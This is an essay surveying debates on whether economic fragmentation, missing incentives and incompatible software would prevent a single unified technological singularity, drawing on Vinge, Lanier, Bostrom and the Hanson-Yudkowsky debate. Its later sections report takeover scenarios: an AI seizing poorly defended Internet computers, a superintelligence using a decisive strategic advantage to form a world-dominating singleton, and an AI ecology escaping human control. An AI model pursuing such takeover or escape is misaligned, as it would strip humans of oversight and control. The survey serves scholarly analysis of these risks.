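# Whether economic fragmentation and incompatible technologies could prevent a unified technological singularity

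## What a unified singularity would be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than people drive change faster than people can follow or control. Most descriptions of it involve superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. In a unified singularity, the machines driving the change would end up as one integrated system.

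Some writers think this outcome will never arrive because nobody has reason to pay for it, society may break down first, and technical systems are too incompatible to join. Others expect one system to outgrow all the rest, and still others expect a singularity of many systems that never merge. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who shaped the idea, did not settle whether the result would be one system or many.

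### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". One such machine would be enough to start the process, but the argument does not imply that only one would exist at the end. Good wrote of ultraintelligent machines, in the plural, designing everything that came later.

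Good also worried about the cost of an ultraintelligent machine. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed about a machine of ordinary ability, but thought that twice the money would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times that, though he allowed that the value could be negative. Yet he doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million, a thousandth of the estimate for Keynes, and suspected that even this would be hard to raise "without first building the machine".

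Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, largely established the present use of the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress would speed up once such minds drove it, partly because they would create even more intelligent minds in even less time. He called the event a singularity because it is a point where "a new reality rules" and the models people use to understand the world stop working.

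He saw four ways to get there. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely coupled to their computers that the pair counts as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain directly. Only the network route involves many parts becoming one entity, and it is the source of the essay's best-known image of a unified singularity. If networking spreads to even the small processors inside everyday objects, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened".

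Vinge hedges that sentence twice, with "if" and "may seem". He was describing how the arrival might look to the people living through it, and he did not explain technically how devices from thousands of makers would come to act as one. In a 1998 mailing-list post, Hal Finney recalled that the singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* seems to come from telepathy-like technology that creates a group mind, rather than from advanced AI.

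Vinge argued that the singularity is unavoidable because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He therefore sees competition between firms and states, which skeptics of a unified singularity treat as an obstacle, as the reason the singularity will come. But his argument does not explain why competitors that had all reached the singularity would then merge.

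### Three claims that do not add up to unity

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited comments on Vinge's essay for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that "the singularity" could refer to at least three different things: verticality (technological change becomes extremely fast), superintelligence (machines far exceed human intellect) and unpredictability (nobody beforehand can know what follows). Eliezer Yudkowsky drew up a similar list of three schools in 2007 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature and credited Bostrom with first noting the three main groups.

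Bostrom wanted to show that the three claims need not all be true together. For instance, very advanced manufacturing might bring progress that is very fast by today's standards, even without superintelligence. Unity can be analyzed in the same way.

A world could be fast-changing, superintelligent and unpredictable and still contain many independent agents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a recent paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that machines able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Ten thousand firms could together produce that rate of change as well as one machine could. Superintelligence is a level of ability, and ten rival laboratories could each own a system that has it. Unpredictability is a limit on what forecasters can know. Bostrom thought that economic reasoning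 would help to predict what competing agents do, but if such predictions became impossible, that would not prove that only one agent remained. Vinge, replying in Hanson's discussion, reduced his own claim to superhuman intelligence and less understandable forms of progress, and left open what form the world would take afterwards.

One of Sandberg's nine meanings comes close to unity. Some theorists treat the singularity as a "metasystem transition", in which separate systems combine into a higher-order system with its own layer of control. The model comes from biology, where cells that once lived alone became the specialized, mutually dependent parts of an animal. Francis Heylighen, who studies such transitions, predicts a global superorganism. This definition includes unity, so if the skeptics' argument works, it rules out this kind of singularity altogether. Anyone who uses another definition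 needs a further argument to show that the singularity would be unified.

### Four meanings of "unified"

People who speak of "one" singularity or "one" superintelligence can have quite different things in mind.

- **One model.** The same program, or copies of it, does all the important work.
- **Open exchange.** Many different systems pass on what they learn so freely that each can use the knowledge of all.
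- **A singleton.** One power sits above all others.
- **One economy.** The whole world's economy changes together, instead of one firm or country leaving the rest behind.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined his term "singleton" as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but a democratic world republic or a dictatorship could also be one without such a machine. Bostrom even counted a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, provided that it coordinates the whole world's behavior. A singleton has no outside rivals, but it can allow competition within its borders. In a mailing-list post of September 1998, Bostrom wrote that it could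 choose to run a "tooth-and-claw ecology" there.

The economic meaning of a unified singularity corresponds to the distinction in Sandberg's overview between a local singularity, in which one entity or small group takes off, and a global one, in which the economy as a whole evolves.

An invented world of two countries, Northland and Southland, shows how far the four meanings can separate.

Suppose both countries run copies of the same model but have since cut every cable between them. Northland uses its copies in factories, while Southland allows its copies only to write poetry. The countries share a model, but they exchange no knowledge and have no common ruler, and only Northland's economy has been transformed.

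In the next case, the two countries have quite different machines from rival laboratories, and the machines share everything they learn. Both governments survive and Southland still bans machines from its factories, so open exchange is the only form of unity present. A singleton exists on its own if a single government conquers both countries, keeps the different machines, forbids them to communicate, and confines industry to the north. A single economy exists on its own if the two governments return and each keeps its machines' knowledge secret, but Southland lifts its factory ban and the border opens to goods and capital. Output then soars in both countries at once, although their machines share no knowledge.

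Of the four, open exchange comes closest to "one integrated system". Isolated copies of one model are alike but not integrated, and a singleton may govern machines that cannot communicate with each other. In his essay, Vinge imagined superhuman minds that communicate at very high and variable bandwidth, with pieces of a self that can merge or be copied. He suggested that the bandwidth of a connection might help to distinguish self from others. If so, the number of systems in the world is partly a matter of degree. Two machines are harder to count as separate if they share every intermediate result than if they swap one file a year.

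### The argument and its three obstacles

The case against a unified singularity comes in looser forms than this, but its parts fit together as follows.

1. A unified singularity requires the leading machines to become one integrated system, and this happens only if somebody joins them.
2. Joining them is a long and expensive job. It needs a payer with a reason to pay, a society that holds together until the job is done, and technologies that engineers can fit to one another.
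3. *Missing incentives:* nobody stands to gain enough to pay for it.
4. *Social breakdown:* society may fall apart before anyone finishes.
5. *Incompatible technology:* separately built systems differ too much to join, or joining them costs more than it is worth.
6. So no unified singularity will form.

A unified singularity would require someone to pay for it, a stable society and compatible technologies, so the certain absence of any one of these would be enough to prevent it. The obstacles are not equally certain, though. Society may break down, but that possibility shows only that a unified singularity may never form. The obstacles of incentive and technology are also linked, because engineers can overcome a good deal of incompatibility if someone will pay for the work.

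The opening premise is probably the most open to challenge. A system that outgrows and replaces its rivals doesn't need to join them, so anyone who expects that outcome will reject the premise. People who expect a singularity of many systems can accept the whole argument and still expect a singularity.

Several terms from economics and computing help make the technical obstacle precise. Two systems are incompatible if they cannot use each other's programs, data or knowledge without extra work. Interoperability is the ability of separately built systems to work together. A network effect is the gain each user gets when more people use the same or a compatible system. Each new telephone subscriber, for example, gives the others one more person to call. Lock-in occurs when a system stays in use because leaving it takes more money or effort than staying, as for an office with twenty years of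 files in one format. A converter is a device or program that lets incompatible systems work together, such as a travel plug. Network effects tend to pull users toward one system, lock-in can keep several in use, and a good converter makes the differences between them matter less.

A technology stack is the set of layers a system needs in order to run, from chips through system software to applications. Two systems may be compatible at one layer and incompatible at another. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions by how much of the stack AI has to improve: a software explosion needs only better software, an AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs better chip production as well. A software explosion might fit inside one company. A full-stack explosion would have to extend to chip factories, so more owners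 would probably have to cooperate.

### No singularity, a later one, or a divided one

Even if the obstacles are real, they could support three different conclusions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The boldest claim is that no singularity happens at all. For this, the obstacles would have to stop machines from becoming superintelligent, not just from joining. Vinge described how this might happen: designers never learn to automate complex design work, hardware stops improving, and the world has some very powerful computers but no superintelligence. Lasting social breakdown could have the same effect. So could a lack of incentives, but only if nobody wanted to fund even separate superintelligent machines, and Vinge's point about competitive advantage is a strong reason to doubt that.

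A more modest conclusion is that fragmentation would delay a singularity. Sandberg discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge, dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, g sets the pace, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date, which in practice marks the point where the model stops applying. If rival blocs split the starting stock into *n* equal pools with no overlap and exchange nothing, each pool follows the same equation from a lower start, and the time until X becomes infinite grows by a factor of n^(φ−1). With four blocs and φ at 1.5, the wait doubles but remains finite. Real blocs already have most of their knowledge in common, which would shorten the delay, but dividing the researchers and chips would lower g and lengthen it.

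The remaining conclusion is that a singularity happens but is not unified. It requires less than the others, only that superintelligent systems stay separate, and it is the conclusion that incompatible technologies most naturally support.

The skeptics' two favorite examples support different conclusions. They use the space program to illustrate how a feasible project can slow down once the money goes elsewhere, which is at best evidence that a singularity could be delayed or stall. They use computer operating systems to illustrate how a technology can spread across the world without ever becoming one system. Operating systems kept improving while they stayed divided, so the analogy suggests a divided singularity and gives no reason to expect that none will come.

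## The case that fragmentation would prevent it

No single author made the whole argument. Its parts come from novelists, computer scientists and a philosopher. Most of them wrote between 1998 and 2014 and were arguing against the singularity in general, not specifically against a unified one. They wrote before today's large language models, so what they said about the AI of their own day is out of date. Their reasoning about money, institutions and software is less dated, and some of it is still persuasive.

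### No business model

The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling (2004) made a short version of the incentive argument in *The Singularity*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation. He said the singularity had no business model, as Stewart Brand (2004) paraphrased it in his summary for the foundation, and dismissed it as an idea left over from the dot-com bubble. Sterling also complained that believers never defined intelligence, which made it easy to "divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed". He added that progress was uneven, since computer networks had accelerated wildly but water networks had not.

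He could find three earlier events that resembled a singularity: the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. The bomb arrived suddenly, changed the world and raised hopes of a new era, but then became one more tool and problem among many.

Sterling returned to the subject when Edge (2013), an online magazine of science and ideas, asked its contributors what people should worry about. He replied that they should not worry about the singularity. This time the phrase about the business model was his own, and he added that "no major power group in our society" wanted to provoke one. Google had just hired Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularize the singularity, but Sterling took this as a sign that the idea had been tamed. He argued that Google, as a commercial enterprise, would not finance an event that ended the human era. He supported this by describing the technology of 2013,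 when hardware was not accelerating beyond control and machines seemed no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. That description is out of date, and the AI spending of the 2020s has also severely tested his economic claim.

The futurist George Dvorsky replied within the month. In *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark* (2013), he argued that companies already had good reasons to pay for each step toward a singularity, because they wanted better phone assistants, faster stock-trading programs and household robots. One AI researcher had estimated that moving from keyword search to real question answering was worth about a trillion dollars. Dvorsky added that the Pentagon would not let another country get ahead, and that scientists would keep working on the problem out of curiosity. He ended with the view of the journalist Kevin Drum, who thought that a singularity,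 if it came, would grow naturally out of better AI and would not need its own business model.

Drum's point is the strongest reply to Sterling. Sterling was looking for a customer for the singularity itself, but a series of customers for smaller improvements would do just as well, just as the industrial revolution happened without anyone commissioning it.

The reply is much weaker as an argument for a *unified* singularity, though. Someone who wants a better search engine pays Google to improve its own system, and gains nothing obvious if Google merges it with the Pentagon's. An arms race even gives rivals a reason to keep their machines separate. So Sterling's question about the business model is still unanswered when it comes to joining systems together.

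### Tools, specialists and slow institutions

Ramez Naam, a novelist who taught at Singularity University, made a narrower claim about incentives in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He argued that firms want useful tools, not minds with a will of their own. He doubted that anyone would buy a self-driving car that might refuse to enter certain neighborhoods or ask for a raise. Building a sentient machine would take research of unknown length, perhaps decades, with no limit on the cost and no obvious product at the end. It would also raise questions investors would rather avoid, such as whether switching the machine off is murder. Naam agreed that people would pay for an AI secretary that seemed sentient, but he expected it to be "all artifice", like the chess programs that people had once supposed would need sentience.

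William Hertling, another novelist, disagreed in a point-by-point reply, *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). He noted that governments and companies were already putting billions of dollars into brain research and AI. He also thought that useful machines need something like opinions. A self-driving car has to choose a route and decide how to avoid an accident. An automated customer-service agent has to please the customer while holding down costs, so it needs goals and flexible ways of meeting them.

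Much of this dispute is about sentience, which superintelligence does not require. A company could refuse to build anything that feels or rebels and still want a machine that does research better than any person. Naam's incentive argument therefore applies only to machines that feel or rebel, and doesn't limit how capable other machines could become. His argument against runaway growth in ability is a separate one, based on diminishing returns.

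In his example, the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The successor would manage only a 19 percent improvement, and the gains would keep shrinking, so that together they would double the first machine's intelligence just once.

A simple model reproduces these figures. Designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of work, each designer works at a speed proportional to its own intelligence, and every generation gets the same amount of time. A team of intelligence 1 builds a machine of intelligence 2, which takes 4 units of work. That machine works twice as fast as the team, so it does 8 units in the same time and builds a machine of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. This second machine does about 11.3 units and builds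 one of intelligence 3.36. In general, a designer of intelligence *M* builds a machine of intelligence 2√*M*, and the series approaches 4, twice the level of the first machine.

The ceiling exists only because every machine in this model designs its successor from scratch. If each could keep the old design and do only the extra work, intelligence would rise by a roughly constant amount per generation, with neither a ceiling nor an explosion. A different exponent would also change the result, and nobody knows the right one. Whichever exponent is right, the argument is about how fast intelligence would grow, not whether a singularity would be unified.

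Naam thought corporations already provided a test case, since they are superhuman minds of a sort and some of them work on improving themselves. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next generation. The doubling time stayed roughly constant, so the progress was impressive but not an explosion.

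Hertling agreed that there would be no sudden takeoff, and added that hardware would limit how fast an AI could test improvements to itself. Suppose the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test for improving itself. If each idea takes ten hours of training and two of testing, one round lasts about 1.4 years, and no one has enough hardware to run many tests at once. But he did not think this ruled out a singularity. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI needs 100 computers after ten years and only one after twenty, and by then there could be a civilization of copies. That world would be unified in one of the senses set out earlier, because a single model would be doing the work everywhere.

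Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for the idea of "smart contracts", reached a conclusion similar to Naam's by considering the division of labor. He argued that a modern economy depends on extreme specialization, and that machines have likewise taken over human intelligence one operation at a time, starting with arithmetic and moving on to logic, accounting and typesetting. Each of these operations had its own period of explosive growth, with no such period for intelligence in general. Even if someone could build a general intelligence, he thought, specialized machines would easily beat it in every market. Szabo also thought that people and computers exchange meaning so poorly that most programming time goes into building user interfaces and converting data.

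A reader of Szabo's blog objected that the market can reward generality too, since Google would profit from a service that answered any question. The reader has turned out to be closer to right. Companies now sell general-purpose models that write programs, translate and do mathematics, although these models often hand a calculation or a search to a specialized program. That supports a weaker version of Szabo's point about the division of labor, which is that a general machine may still have reason to use specialists instead of doing their work itself.

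The philosopher Max More was the most willing of these writers to grant that superintelligence would arrive. In Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, he forecast a "surge" rather than a singularity. He argued that a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines before it could change much. It would also have to wait for experimental results and would mostly work at the pace of the slower organizations around it. As a precedent, he cited office computers, which businesses had used for decades before productivity began to improve visibly, and then only when they reorganized their work around the machines. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced robotics and nanotechnology, where physical change could come much faster.

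More meant this as a case against sudden change, and it is quite persuasive as one, but it is a poor argument for fragmentation. If a superintelligence can get things done only by trading with everyone else, it will pull the rest of the economy along with it, as More expected. Slow institutions might therefore help to produce an economically unified singularity.

### Brittle software

Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who coined the term "virtual reality", supplied most of the argument from incompatible technology. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he answered colleagues who expected computers to overwhelm humanity, perhaps around 2020. He thought they had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which break for reasons people can't always trace.

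Lanier began with what he called brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends," meaning that one wrong character can stop an otherwise perfect program. In a later essay, he wrote that living things tolerate small errors much better. Most changes to a gene make little or no difference, so evolution can proceed by small steps, whereas a random change to a program tends to cause a crash from which the programmer learns nothing.

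Because changing old code is risky, programmers leave it in place and build on top of it. As a system grows, legacy code makes up more of it, and more effort goes into dealing with incompatibilities between pieces that different people wrote for different purposes. Planning ahead would help, but it takes time, and programmers under pressure to release the next version choose shortcuts that make later programmers' work harder. Lanier suspected that some of these bad habits would appear even if machines wrote the code.

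Doubling the size of a problem also usually more than doubles the time needed to solve it. Lanier once owned a laptop that took about an hour to index all its files. Ten years later, indexing ran overnight on a far faster laptop. Disk capacity had grown more quickly than the speed of the connections to the disks, so the faster processor had to wait for data.

Lanier gave no formula for how the work of joining systems grows, but it might grow with the number of pairs. If every pair of programs needs its own converter, ten programs need 45 converters and a hundred need 4,950. If all hundred adopt a common format, each needs only one converter, for a total of a hundred. Incompatibility could therefore keep systems apart for good only if something prevented them from adopting a common format.

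Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped to avoid the problem by letting one part of a system, such as a neural network running on the Linux operating system, improve until it could rewrite everything beneath it. Lanier replied that software, like nature, builds fast-changing layers on top of slow ones, and that because the slow layers set the limits, a layer that can change fast "can't change very much". Germs quickly evolve resistance to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can write a small web program in an afternoon, but it will look much like all the others.

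Lanier used biology to show where this leads, and the passage is his most relevant to whether a singularity would be unified. Biotechnology firms and laboratories were building valuable databases and models, but each worked in isolation and expected everyone else to conform to its system. The result was "a fractured mess of data and modeling fiefdoms" rather than a "giant monolithic electronic brain" of biological knowledge, and tired researchers moved data from one fiefdom to another by hand. Lanier predicted that if hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre, Earth would eventually become "a planet of helpdesks", with almost everyone alive occupied in maintaining computers.

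He expected the mess to last only until people learned to write software that could bridge the bubbles on its own. In 2000 he joked about this as a "fabled future time", but AI agents that write and connect programs have since made it a practical question.

Lanier was also less certain than his tone suggests. He wrote that everything depended on whether software is unwieldy because of human error or by its nature, and he claimed only "metaphorical support" for the second possibility. His metaphor was natural evolution, which has remained slow over billions of years.

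### Replies to Lanier

Kurzweil (2001) replied the following year in *One Half of an Argument*, attributing Lanier's doubts to "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to miss the long-term trend. His example was the biochemists who, in 1985, had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and scoffed at a plan to finish the rest in fifteen years. Kurzweil agreed that software improves more slowly than hardware, but said it does still improve. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, compared with about every year for the price-performance of processors. He cited his own teams, in which three or four people did in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more a quarter of a century earlier. That is a gain of very roughly fifteen times, which fits a six-year doubling, but one person's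 recollection of his own projects is weak evidence for a general growth rate.

Kurzweil's better argument was that software that organizes itself in response to data can become more complex without becoming more brittle. Lanier had in mind programs that people write line by line, while Kurzweil worked on pattern recognition, using neural networks and other self-organizing methods. Kurzweil cited the brain as proof. He estimated that the genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet it gives rise to the brain's 100 trillion connections because it specifies a process of growth and learning rather than the finished wiring. Modern AI supports his argument, since it consists largely of neural networks that learn from data. But even a network that tolerates noisy data runs on ordinary chips, drivers and operating systems, and Lanier's complaints about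 those are harder to dismiss.

Kurzweil answered the point about entrenched systems by citing the Internet, which kept expanding even though it needed an enormous infrastructure. Lanier could fairly have cited the same example. The Internet expanded at its edges, where anyone could add a website or a service, while its basic protocols changed very little, as he said happens when fast-changing layers sit on slow-changing ones.

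Lanier also brought the space program into this exchange, though for a different purpose than later skeptics. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he accused Kurzweil of choosing data points to fit the curve he wanted. A pessimist could do the same, he said, by drawing a line from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the recent failures on Mars, and concluding that space exploration would inevitably wind down. Lanier did not consider this "a meaningful extrapolation", and used it to show that any such curve can prove little, even one that points downward.

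Lanier took up the economic side in *The Gory Antigora* (2006), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. He argued that brittleness leads to lock-in because the more software people build on an idea, the more it costs to change that idea. His example was the computer file. Ted Nelson, who invented the idea of linked digital content, and Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, both opposed files because they would create incompatibilities. Both men wanted one giant field of data with no internal boundaries. Every major operating system adopted files anyway, and Lanier thought computer scientists were less likely to abandon the file than physicists were to abandon the photon.

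Lanier concluded that if software stays brittle, it will have "a huge dampening effect" on any very rapid takeoff. But he also argued that lock-in creates monopolies, which weakens the case that incompatibility keeps the world divided. Businesses bought Windows and Word because other businesses had them, and because their own records were readable only in Microsoft's formats. When systems cannot work together, users have a strong reason to choose the same one. Incompatibility may therefore unify word processors even if it fragments biology's databases, and Lanier did not say which case superintelligent machines would resemble.

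The open-source programmer Eric Raymond attacked both parts of this argument in his *Reply to Lanier*. He wrote that biology is less forgiving than Lanier supposed. A single mutation in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects, and people underestimate such failures because most of the victims die before birth. He considered robust software a hard engineering problem, not a mystery, and said that Linux and Macintosh users already had far less trouble than Windows users. Raymond also thought lock-in destroys itself. Once a monopolist has sold to everyone, it can keep its profits growing only by raising prices, and eventually staying costs customers more than leaving. In his view, this was why proprietary networking systems had given way to TCP/IP, the Internet's open protocols.

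John Perry Barlow, a campaigner for a free Internet, agreed with part of Lanier's argument. In *Reply to Lanier* (2006), he wrote that the prevailing model of software was "antievolutionary" and that monopolies naturally form around it.

Raymond's example counts against the expectation that incompatible technologies will stay separate. TCP/IP replaced separate networks with a common standard that almost every computer now uses. However, it unified only one layer of the technology stack. Computers that use TCP/IP still run different operating systems and store their data in different formats.

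### The Age of Failed Dreams

In another talk for the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) worked out step by step how a singularity might fail to happen. He described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody ever learns to write the necessary software.

It starts with large projects, where programmers try to exploit ever more powerful hardware and their failures become too severe for any amount of money to hide. Attempts at total automation go disastrously wrong. Vinge observed that human air-traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point at once.

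In Vinge's scenario, customers then lose interest in better hardware because no one can make use of it. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law (the regular doubling of computing power) fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly because it depends on new generations of computers that never come. Data storage keeps improving longest because its structure is simple and regular. People end up with superb entertainment and huge databases, but no software to exploit the data. By 2040, aging nerds in retirement homes are asking why the singularity never happened.

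This account connects the obstacles of technology and incentive more tightly than the others do. Lanier had assumed that hardware would keep improving while software lagged behind. Vinge saw that bad software could stop hardware from improving too, by removing the reason to buy it. The weak point is that everything after the failed projects depends on falling demand. A few commercial successes would keep customers buying chips, and the chips would keep the research going, so the same feedback could sustain progress instead of stopping it. AI companies' high demand for hardware in the 2020s suggests that this is what has happened so far.

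Vinge did not predict this future. He told his audience that he still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, then sketched what might follow a failed singularity, including repeated cycles of collapse and recovery.

### Who denies what

Sterling said of the singularity in 2013, "It's just not happening." In an essay excerpted in Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011), the novelist Charles Stross expected machines to become steadily better at serving people's needs, without a hard or a slow takeoff. Szabo also rejected the idea of a singularity, although he allowed that computers might speed up economic growth for a time before growth slowed. Sterling did not change his mind when ChatGPT appeared. He described the excitement and dread that followed as a kind of carnival, and expected it to end in a hangover rather than a singularity.

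Lanier's denial was conditional. In the manifesto he saw no sign that faster hardware could overcome the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". In 2006 he called the nature of software a "wild card" and said that a takeoff would become possible if someone eliminated its brittleness, though he warned readers not to believe every computer scientist who claimed to know how. Only the Bohemian's interview *Jaron Lanier* presents him as ruling out a takeoff completely, and its most categorical statements are in the interviewer's words.

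Naam and More mainly argued that superintelligence would be delayed. In a debate with Dvorsky, published as *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam said he "100%" believed that smarter-than-human machines were possible in principle, but he thought they were much harder to build than enthusiasts supposed. He also objected to the word "singularity" because nothing would literally go to infinity. According to More, the step from human-level machines to greatly superior ones might take years, decades or even centuries. Both described a future in which superintelligence arrives but people have more time to adjust to it.

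Hardly anyone in this group accepted that a singularity would happen and denied only that it would be unified. Sterling came close in 2004, when he supposed for the sake of argument that a singularity did happen. He said there would be several, on different schedules, and that they would keep coming. Szabo insisted that the many kinds of machine intelligence were in no sense singular, but he also rejected the singularity itself. In his remarks on biology, Lanier described knowledge that stays in pieces, but he used this to argue that progress would be slow, not that it would be fast and divided.

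Dvorsky gave the clearest picture of a divided singularity while defending the idea. He told Naam to imagine an exploding "digital ecology" of expert systems, some improving or copying themselves, all competing for resources with goals that might conflict. No single mind would be in charge, but the whole could still escape human understanding and control. Dvorsky also mentioned a proposal to grow every advanced AI from one carefully designed "seed" so that all would be safe. He thought designing the seed would be extremely difficult, and stopping other developers from building an AI without it would be just as hard.

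## The case that one system would outgrow the rest

Dvorsky's digital ecology stays divided only as long as no competitor pulls far ahead. If one does, it could unify the singularity by taking over the others rather than merging with them, and the difficulty of joining systems would no longer matter. The lack of a business model, which Sterling raises, would also be less of a problem, because investors would be funding their own project's growth and nobody would have to pay for integration.

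This outcome would begin with a local takeoff, an intelligence explosion inside one project that leaves the rest of the economy behind. Yudkowsky, who thought this likely, and Hanson, who thought it unlikely, debated it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

### Why Engelbart did not take over the world

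Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for making better tools. UberTool sells almost nothing and improves its tools in private until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would improve one another, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood what computers could do years before most people did, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from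 a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over the world, while Engelbart had not. He attributed the difference mainly to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor. A computer mouse may make a programmer a little faster, but not more intelligent. An AI that improves its own program can use the improved version for the next round of work.

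Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor leads the others. The lead widens if winning once makes it easier to win again, if the leader can easily seize a valuable resource before anyone else, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. The lead narrows if competitors need inputs from each other, if information leaks, or if they share standards, because similar designs make leaked information easier to use. He observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less inequality between the winners and the rest. He attributed the smaller inequality mainly to information leaking more easily.

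Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. He thought competitors with different designs would vary more in performance. He also pointed out that many people can use the same good design, but an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the Internet could then defend them against other AIs.

### Can AIs trade what they know?

In a December 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson quoted and answered Yudkowsky's argument that AIs of different designs could hardly trade knowledge. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, Yudkowsky wrote, "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". Nobody at the time could buy a standard package of knowledge and plug it into a new chess player or data-mining program. Developers found it easier to let the new system learn everything again from examples. Yudkowsky therefore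 expected the gains to stay inside the project that made them, rather than spread through an economy of AIs that improved together by trading knowledge and skills.

Hanson answered that almost every new technology starts out in a wide variety of styles and then converges. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail tubes, for example, once seemed reasonable. As people learn what works, network effects lock in the popular designs, and those who keep to odd standards are marginalized. He said that AI researchers had incompatible systems because they were more interested in writing papers than in making real products, and that commercial developers try much harder to match standards. He also thought that human-level AI would need a vast store of accumulated knowledge, so groups that could share improvements would beat loners who started from scratch. He hoped that Cyc, a long-running project to write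 down common-sense knowledge for computers, might start this sharing.

One reader suggested that security would be a further barrier. A system that imports raw knowledge from a rival has to make sure the rival has not hidden anything malicious in it, which is not easy.

AI did not develop quite as either man expected. Hanson called the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture "pure fantasy", yet today's language models acquired most of their knowledge in roughly that way. Yudkowsky saw a field with many different architectures, but the leading companies have since converged on similar neural networks and train them on much of the same public text, as Hanson's account of standards would predict. Their models can also exchange a lot of information in ordinary language and code, even if they cannot simply swap internal parts.

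### How incompatibility could help a winner

If Yudkowsky was right about trade, incompatible technologies can help one project outgrow the rest as well as help keep the world divided. Suppose one project has 30 percent of the world's AI research capacity and seven others have 10 percent each. If the seven can share their improvements, they have 70 percent between them and will probably overtake the leader. If their systems are too different for that, they can't combine to beat the leader, which is three times the size of its nearest rival.

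Severe incompatibility therefore makes a merger harder but a takeover easier. The leader benefits most if its own systems work together smoothly while those of different companies do not. Brittle software of the kind Lanier described would also cause trouble within companies, slowing the leader along with everyone else.

Incompatibility alone does not produce a winner, because isolated projects that start equal and grow at the same rate will stay equal. For one system to outgrow the rest, something must also turn a small lead into a large one.

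### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. He argued that whether a project gets one depends on how long the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts compared with the gap between the leader and the next project. In past technology races, such as the one for nuclear weapons, that gap was typically a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish before any other project begins its own. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably advance together. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

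A power with a decisive strategic advantage forms a singleton only if it uses that advantage. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to take over the world. Bostrom suggested that human leaders hold back partly because they are unsure of success, value each gain in power less than the last, and need the cooperation of many people with their own aims. A superintelligent machine might have none of these reasons. Its goals could require unlimited resources, and it could estimate its chances more accurately and work through copies that share its goals. He therefore thought that a power with superintelligence and a large enough lead would probably form a singleton.

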